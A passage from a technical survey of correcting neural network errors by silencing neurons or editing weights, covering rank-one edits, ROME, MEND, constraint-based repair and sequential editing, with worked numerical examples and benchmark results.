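They did the same with the model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly predicted that "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking". They then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This may or may not be true given the first sentence, so the right answer is "neutral", but the model predicted "contradiction". One of its neurons detects "nobody" in the second sentence, and has a weight of 0.047 to "contradiction" and −0.053 to "neutral". If the neuron's activation rises by 10, the "contradiction"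 logit rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1 relative to the "neutral" logit, which multiplies the odds of "contradiction" over "neutral" by about 2.7.

Mu and Andreas present these as examples and do not give a success rate. If the pasted patch is too small, the network still predicts the original class. The igloo worked fairly reliably across sizes and positions, while an edit meant to change the prediction from "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. The blue water also changed the predictions of several other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests a bias in the data. The igloo worked only on the network they had examined, so this error seems to depend on that network's own neurons.

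*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* mistakenly treats a prediction as confirmed in a similar test. MILAN described one neuron as responding to both animals and vehicles. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labeled the picture "amphibian". In ImageNet's list of classes, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, so the label was nearly right. The researchers took it for an animal label unrelated to the vehicle, but it is not evidence that the neuron makes the classifier confuse vehicles with animals.

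### When switching neurons off works

Switching neurons off fixes a mistake without damaging correct outputs only if the mistake depends on a small set of neurons that correct outputs do not need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong answer to the decimal question leads by 1.5 logits, and that three neurons contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to that lead. If nothing else in the model changes in response, switching off the two largest contributors produces a tie, and switching off all three puts the right answer ahead by 0.4.

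Suppose that on a question about dates, the right answer leads by only 0.3, and one of the three neurons contributes 0.5 to that lead. The same edit then puts a wrong answer ahead by 0.2. So whether an edit causes errors on other questions depends on how large the right answer's lead was, as well as on what the neurons do.

Silencing a neuron with one clear meaning can cause this problem, since a date neuron is unhelpful for decimals but useful for dates. Its description at least suggests which other questions to check. Silencing a polysemantic neuron can damage answers that its description gives no reason to check. For example, someone who silenced the "John" neuron in Llama to stop the model from naming a password-cracking tool might also change its answers about the fourth Gospel.

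Applying the edit only to certain inputs, such as comparisons of decimals, can limit the damage. But a program that can recognize those inputs could send them to a calculator instead.

Redundancy can cause the opposite problem, where the edit changes nothing. Removing any one of the six neurons that handle the word after "an" had almost no effect. If a mistake is similarly redundant, an editor has to silence several neurons, and silencing each one can have side effects. Attribution may miss these neurons, because two neurons that can each produce the wrong answer alone may both have a gradient of zero. Later layers may also make up for part of what the edit removes.

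The best neuron to change is one that decides by itself whether the model makes the error, while other neurons can preserve the right outputs. A single neuron can sometimes have that much influence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, multiplying one neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 2 was enough to change most answers from a state's capital to the state. Because that experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, it does not show how often the mistakes a model makes without intervention depend on one neuron.

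### What a corrected answer proves

Attribution picks out neurons that push towards the wrong answer, so silencing them should tend to correct the answer even if every description of them is wrong. A successful correction therefore mostly confirms the attribution. To test the Bible-verse explanation, an experimenter could silence other neurons with equal attribution but unrelated descriptions. If that corrects the answer just as often, the original correction gives the explanation no special support.

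When a question has only two possible answers, a user can also correct the output by accident, especially by trying several groups of neurons. If ten irrelevant groups each have an independent 20% chance of flipping the answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The image studies controlled for this with random units and with an ordering that ignored the descriptions.

Different interventions can also correct the same mistake. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* repaired the decimal comparison by intervening on attention, and the simple format corrected it with no intervention inside the model. These remedies may act on different stages of one computation, so the success of one doesn't show where the error starts. Mu and Andreas similarly warn that their formulas should not count as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

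### Simpler remedies

On the one question compared, changing the prompt's format took the failure rate from 100% to zero, and anyone can do it without access to the model's activations. An activation edit would have to offer something more than prompting does, such as better accuracy on other decimals or a correction that works inside the chat template, which a deployed chatbot needs.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse autoencoders and related feature-learning tools in applications. This does not show whether supervised methods also outperform neuron edits, but neuron edits need to be compared with them.

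Neither image study compares its repair with retraining. The generator's repair takes only ten minutes of inspection, so retraining would have to work much better to be worth doing. For the classifier, the obvious alternative is to remove the written names from the training images and retrain, which I expect would recover more than 3 of the 11 lost points. But someone would first have to know that the classifier was reading the names. MILAN describes 300 of the classifier's 1,024 units as responding to text, which makes the problem hard to miss. This may be more useful than switching off 8 of those units.

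## Correcting a prediction by changing weights

A weight edit is permanent, unlike an activation edit. Because every input passes through the same weights, an edit made to correct one answer can change others.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a good edit must achieve, using the example of a language model from 2019 that still outputs Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her.

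- Reliability. The edited model answers "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?"
- Generality. It gives the same answer to related inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?"
- Locality. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, stay the same.

Retraining the model with the correction added to its data is slow, and the original data may no longer exist. A lookup table that overrides the model on one exact input is reliable, takes little computation and leaves other predictions unchanged. But it does not generalize, as Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks*. The model would repeat the mistake on a paraphrase, or on a photograph of the same object from another angle.

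### The smallest change that corrects one answer

Take a single neuron with the weights w = (2, −1) and no nonlinear function. On the input x = (1, 1) its output is 2 − 1 = 1, and suppose the right output is −1. The change in the weights, Δ, has to satisfy

Δ · x = −2

Many changes do this, including (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Any change Δ is the sum of a part that points along x and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes Δ longer without affecting Δ · x, so it must be zero in the smallest change. That leaves Δ = c × x, and since x · x = 2, c must be −1. The new weights are (1, −2).

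For an output y and a target t, the general formula is

Δ = (t − y) × x / (x · x)

On any other input z, the output changes by (t − y) × (x · z) / (x · x). The side effects therefore depend only on how much z overlaps with x:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

The output for (1, 0) should have moved all the way to −1 if (1, 0) is a paraphrase of the corrected input, and stayed at 2 if it is an unrelated question. A single corrected example doesn't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart, so every editing method has to get it from somewhere else.

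A whole layer works the same way. Let W be its weight matrix, with one row per output, let k be its input and let v be the output we want. Applying the formula to every row gives

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of k. It therefore has rank one, and the change is called a rank-one edit.

### Why fine-tuning on one example fails

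Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model, here on just the corrected example. For the single neuron, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x, so fine-tuning reaches the same weights (1, −2). In a deep network, fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and its objective includes only the corrected example.

Sinitsin and colleagues measured the damage on a ResNet-18 with an error rate of 6.3% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave a test image a random label, fine-tuned the network until it predicted that label, and measured the error on the whole test set again. Across 1,000 separate edits, plain gradient descent on all the layers changed the error rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points, or about 380 of the 10,000 test images. Most of the damage was to images from the edited image's original class. A better optimizer, restricted to one part of the network, reduced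 the change to 1.77 points.

The conflict between generality and locality is clearer in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. They used false statements because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. To test locality, they prompt the model about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

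Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, made the edit succeed every time, and the edit carried over to 96.6% of paraphrases. But the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model gave the right answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting how far each weight could move kept that share at 78.6%, but the edit then carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases.

Mitchell and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the model's outputs instead of changes to its weights. In GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this nearly eliminated the damage to other text, but the success rate on the edits and their variants fell from 55% to 40%.

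### Learning how to edit

One remedy is to prepare the model before anyone finds a mistake. Sinitsin and colleagues call this editable training. At each training step, they pick an image and a random label, carry out the edit with up to ten gradient steps, and then minimize

ordinary loss + c₁ × (how far the edit falls short) + c₂ × (how much other predictions change)

They compute the gradient of this sum through the edit itself, so training moves the network's starting weights to values where later edits do less harm. On CIFAR-10, the average change in error fell to 0.86 points, while the error rate before any edit stayed at 6.3%. Training took about 2.5 times as long.

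The method can also be applied to an existing model through extra training. For photographs that ImageNet classifiers usually get wrong, it reduced the damage per edit from 4.54 points to 0.15. Extra training without the editing terms reduced it to 1.62, so some of the gain comes from the extra training itself.

Their test of generality is harder to interpret. After editing the model's prediction for one photograph, they checked the most similar photograph in the test set, and the model assigned it the same new class about 86% of the time. They count this as a success, but it is one only if the second photograph belongs to that class.

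MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, doesn't change the original model until an edit is needed. It trains small helper networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update. The gradient of a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries. A simple linear helper that took all of them as input would need about 2 trillion parameters, even if it produced only rank-one updates.

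But the gradient from one example at one token is a rank-one matrix, δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Together, u and δ have only 20,000 entries. The helper network converts them into two new vectors, whose product becomes the update.

MEND trains the helpers on practice edits, so they learn from examples which inputs an edit should affect. Each practice edit comes with a rephrased question, to which the edited model should give the new answer, and an unrelated input, on which its output should not change. On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits and their variants, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and harmed the model's performance on other text about a quarter as much.

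An edit can still affect predictions it wasn't meant to change. After one edit taught a model that Andrés Manuel López Obrador was Mexico's new president, the model also named him as the vice president.

### Repairs found by solving constraints

A different approach specifies requirements that the repaired network must satisfy and uses a solver to find the smallest weight change that meets them. This is hard because a weight before a ReLU both sets a neuron's activation when the neuron is on and helps determine which inputs turn it on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that a 2020 method by Goldberger and colleagues could repair an aircraft network on only 3 inputs after running for several days.

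Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the weights. The old copy determines which neurons are on, and the repaired copy computes the values. With the old copy fixed, the output depends linearly on the changes to any one layer, so fast standard solvers can solve the problem.

In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired outputs have to lie between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. In terms of the changes to three weights, the outputs are

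−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, both just inside the limits. If no solution exists, the solver proves that none does.

For ReLU networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The network is linear within each of many regions, and the repair does not move the regions' boundaries, so if the requirement holds at the corners of a region, it holds everywhere inside.

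They used this on an aircraft collision-avoidance network that violated a safety rule, and repaired ten two-dimensional slices of its input space in 21 seconds. The repaired network also followed the rule on 5,176 of 5,466 other inputs where the original network had been wrong. It stayed correct on all 5,466 tested inputs where the original had been correct. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more of the errors but introduced new ones on 650 of the inputs that had been correct.

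The guarantee covers only the listed requirements and the size of the weight change, not generality or locality, and fine-tuning can sometimes do better on both. Repairing the last layer of a digit classifier for foggy images raised accuracy by 46.0 points on new foggy digits and lowered it by 5.9 on clear ones. Fine-tuning with one learning rate gained 60.0 points on foggy digits and lost 3.2 on clear ones, but with another it gained 37.7 and lost 31.4. The solver needs no learning-rate tuning, which is part of its appeal. The largest network in these tests had about 730,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a language model.

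### ROME and the weighted rank-one edit

The last family of methods rewrites a single layer. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) aim to change a rule the classifier uses, rather than a single prediction, with almost no new data. For example, a classifier may associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in pastures.

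ROME, the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes a single fact in a language model. It edits the weights that turn MLP neurons' activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory, in which the pattern of neuron activations is a key and the resulting output is a value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

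1. Find the key. Place "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the MLP neurons' activations at the name's last token.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains a building.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the value.

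The plain rank-one edit would do for the third step, but it treats all directions alike. ROME instead tries to protect the inputs that the layer normally receives. For a single output with the weights w, let k₁, k₂ and so on be those other inputs. The edit should minimize the total squared change in their outputs,

(Δ · k₁)² + (Δ · k₂)² + … = ΔᵀCΔ, where C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

while satisfying Δ · k = t − y on the edited key k. At the minimum, the gradient of the first expression has to be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so CΔ is a multiple of k. Solving for Δ gives

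Δ = (t − y) × C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and for the whole matrix,

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If C treats all directions equally, this reduces to the plain edit. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

If the earlier neuron with weights (2, −1) usually receives the input (1, 0) four times for every (0, 1), then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1). The change is (−0.4, −1.6), so the new weights are (1.6, −2.6). The edited input (1, 1) again gives −1. The table shows how the outputs for the other inputs change.

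| Input | Original output | After the plain edit | After the weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), common | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| (0, 1), less common | −1 | −2 | −2.6 |
| (1, −1), never seen | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |

The total squared change over the five usual inputs falls from 5 to 3.2, but the outputs for rarer inputs change more. The output for (1, −1), which the plain edit left alone, now changes by 1.2. An edit can therefore look very local on ordinary text and still disturb the outputs for unusual inputs.

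On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also on paraphrases | Neighbours still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, limited change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

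After MEND was trained on CounterFact itself, its edits carried over to 97.0% of paraphrases, but only 5.5% of neighbours stayed right. MEND's practice edits use randomly chosen unrelated inputs, so it probably never learned to leave close neighbours unchanged.

Random inputs are also a poor test of locality. On an older question-answering benchmark, fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on other facts chosen at random by only one percentage point, from 24.2% to 23.2%. Someone using only that benchmark would have missed the damage to neighbours.

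### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using a method they call causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the recorded activations, and see how much of the answer's probability returns.

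The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by 1.6. Restoring a single MLP layer did almost nothing. Edits also generalized best at that token and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

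That agreement holds for averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the layer ROME is usually applied to in this model, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

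Those two percentages make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME raised the new answer's probability by an average of more than 96% of the possible amount in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

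Tracing helped most in choosing which layer to edit when the editing task resembled tracing, with the model trained to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing result.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Because each layer adds to the token's list, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact, just as copying a signal into one place can change an answer that normally depends on another place.

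Tracing still has some use despite this finding, because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues also tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Knowledge neurons

ROME changes the output weights of nearly every neuron in a layer. In 2021, Dai and colleagues had proposed a method that comes closer to editing single neurons. They argued that a small set of "knowledge neurons" in BERT expresses each fact. They found these neurons with integrated gradients, an attribution method, and checked them by suppressing or amplifying their activations to see whether the fact became less or more probable. To replace a fact, they changed only those neurons' output weights, adding a scaled copy of the vector that represents the new answer.

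Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer in 28.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2% before it. The method came from work on a different kind of model, so this result may understate how well it can work, but editing a set of neurons that held the fact should have had a larger effect.

In 2024, Niu and colleagues challenged both the interpretation and the editing. They showed that the same procedures can find and edit neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They concluded that MLP weights store complicated patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification. Their objection also applies to ROME, since an edit can change which word follows a name without changing what the model can infer about the person.

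### What an edited model fails to work out

A model edited to say that a footballer has moved to a club in Madrid should also change its answer about which city he works in. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. They found that the leading editing methods did not change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked better.

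ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. An edited model may also make up claims that fit the edit. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

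*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for newer models. The portability score measures whether a model can use an edited fact to answer other questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single ROME edit raised the portability score from 7.1 to 17.4 but lowered the locality score from 56.7 to 23.4. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, both scores fell.

Near-perfect success rates also depend on how researchers check the answer. Many benchmarks test each token of the answer after giving the model the correct tokens before it. Suppose the edited answer should be "New York City" but the model begins with "Los". The test marks that token wrong, then gives the model "New" and later "New York", so the model can still score two out of three even though a user would have seen an answer starting with "Los".

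In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues removed this help and let the models write their own answers to ordinary questions. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The earlier figures are therefore a poor guide to how well edited models would work for users.

### Many edits to one model

A deployed model needs repeated corrections. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that these are harder to make than a single correction because small side effects accumulate and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

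In the two-weight neuron, a second edit overwrites half of the first correction. After the plain edit, the weights are (1, −2), and the input (1, 0) gives 1 instead of 2. Restoring this output to 2 changes the weights to (2, −2). The first input, (1, 1), then gives 0 instead of the −1 set by the first edit.

Making the edits all at once doesn't avoid the problem. In a small question-answering model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous ones. An editable-training method reached only 11%.

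AlphaEdit, presented at ICLR in 2025, tries to protect existing knowledge more strictly than ROME. It restricts each edit to directions nearly orthogonal to the protected inputs. If the neuron must keep its output on (1, 0), the edit can change only the second weight. The new weights are (2, −3), which give −1 on (1, 1) and still give 2 on (1, 0). The output on the unprotected input (1, −1) rises from 3 to 5. If (0, 1) also needed protection, no edit would be possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but each additional protected fact leaves fewer directions for later edits.

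*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) chose AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit to represent mainstream editing methods. The evidence on whether such methods still work after many successive edits is discouraging. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row and then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute.

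| Method and model | MMLU score after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit on Qwen | 27.5% |
| MEMIT on Mistral | 24.3% |
| Aggressive LoRA on Mistral | 21.3% |
| MEMIT on Qwen | 60.5% |

The first three models did no better than chance. Their success rate on the edits was still 100%, and the usual test on neighbouring subjects showed nothing remarkable. These tests require short answers of the kind the edits concern, so a model can pass them after losing most of its other abilities. The experimenters used the methods' published settings, except that they estimated MEMIT's equivalent of C from less text than usual. That might have hurt MEMIT, but it can't explain AlphaEdit's result. MEMIT destroyed one model but not the other, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of how a method will affect another.

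Other studies from 2026 also find that performance declines as edits accumulate, though the decline starts at different points. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* finds the same for earlier methods after 4,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It proposes multiplying the weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding to it, which keeps the overall size of the weights the same regardless of the number of edits. The paper reports that this largely preserves the model's general abilities, but later studies usually test a method harder than the paper that introduces it.

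Models that handle both images and text can fail sooner. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every method's performance had dropped sharply by 50 edits. By 250 edits, the performance of two methods that fine-tune the last language layer had fallen to almost zero on both sizes of Qwen3-VL. These methods did much better on recent edits than on early ones, so the models were forgetting.

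In the same study, GRACE and WISE, which keep corrections in a separate memory, had more stable average scores, mainly because they left unrelated answers alone. An editor that changed nothing would get a perfect score on that measure, called locality. Both methods' success on the corrections themselves declined, and WISE did about equally badly on early and recent ones, which suggests that the stored edits interfere with one another.
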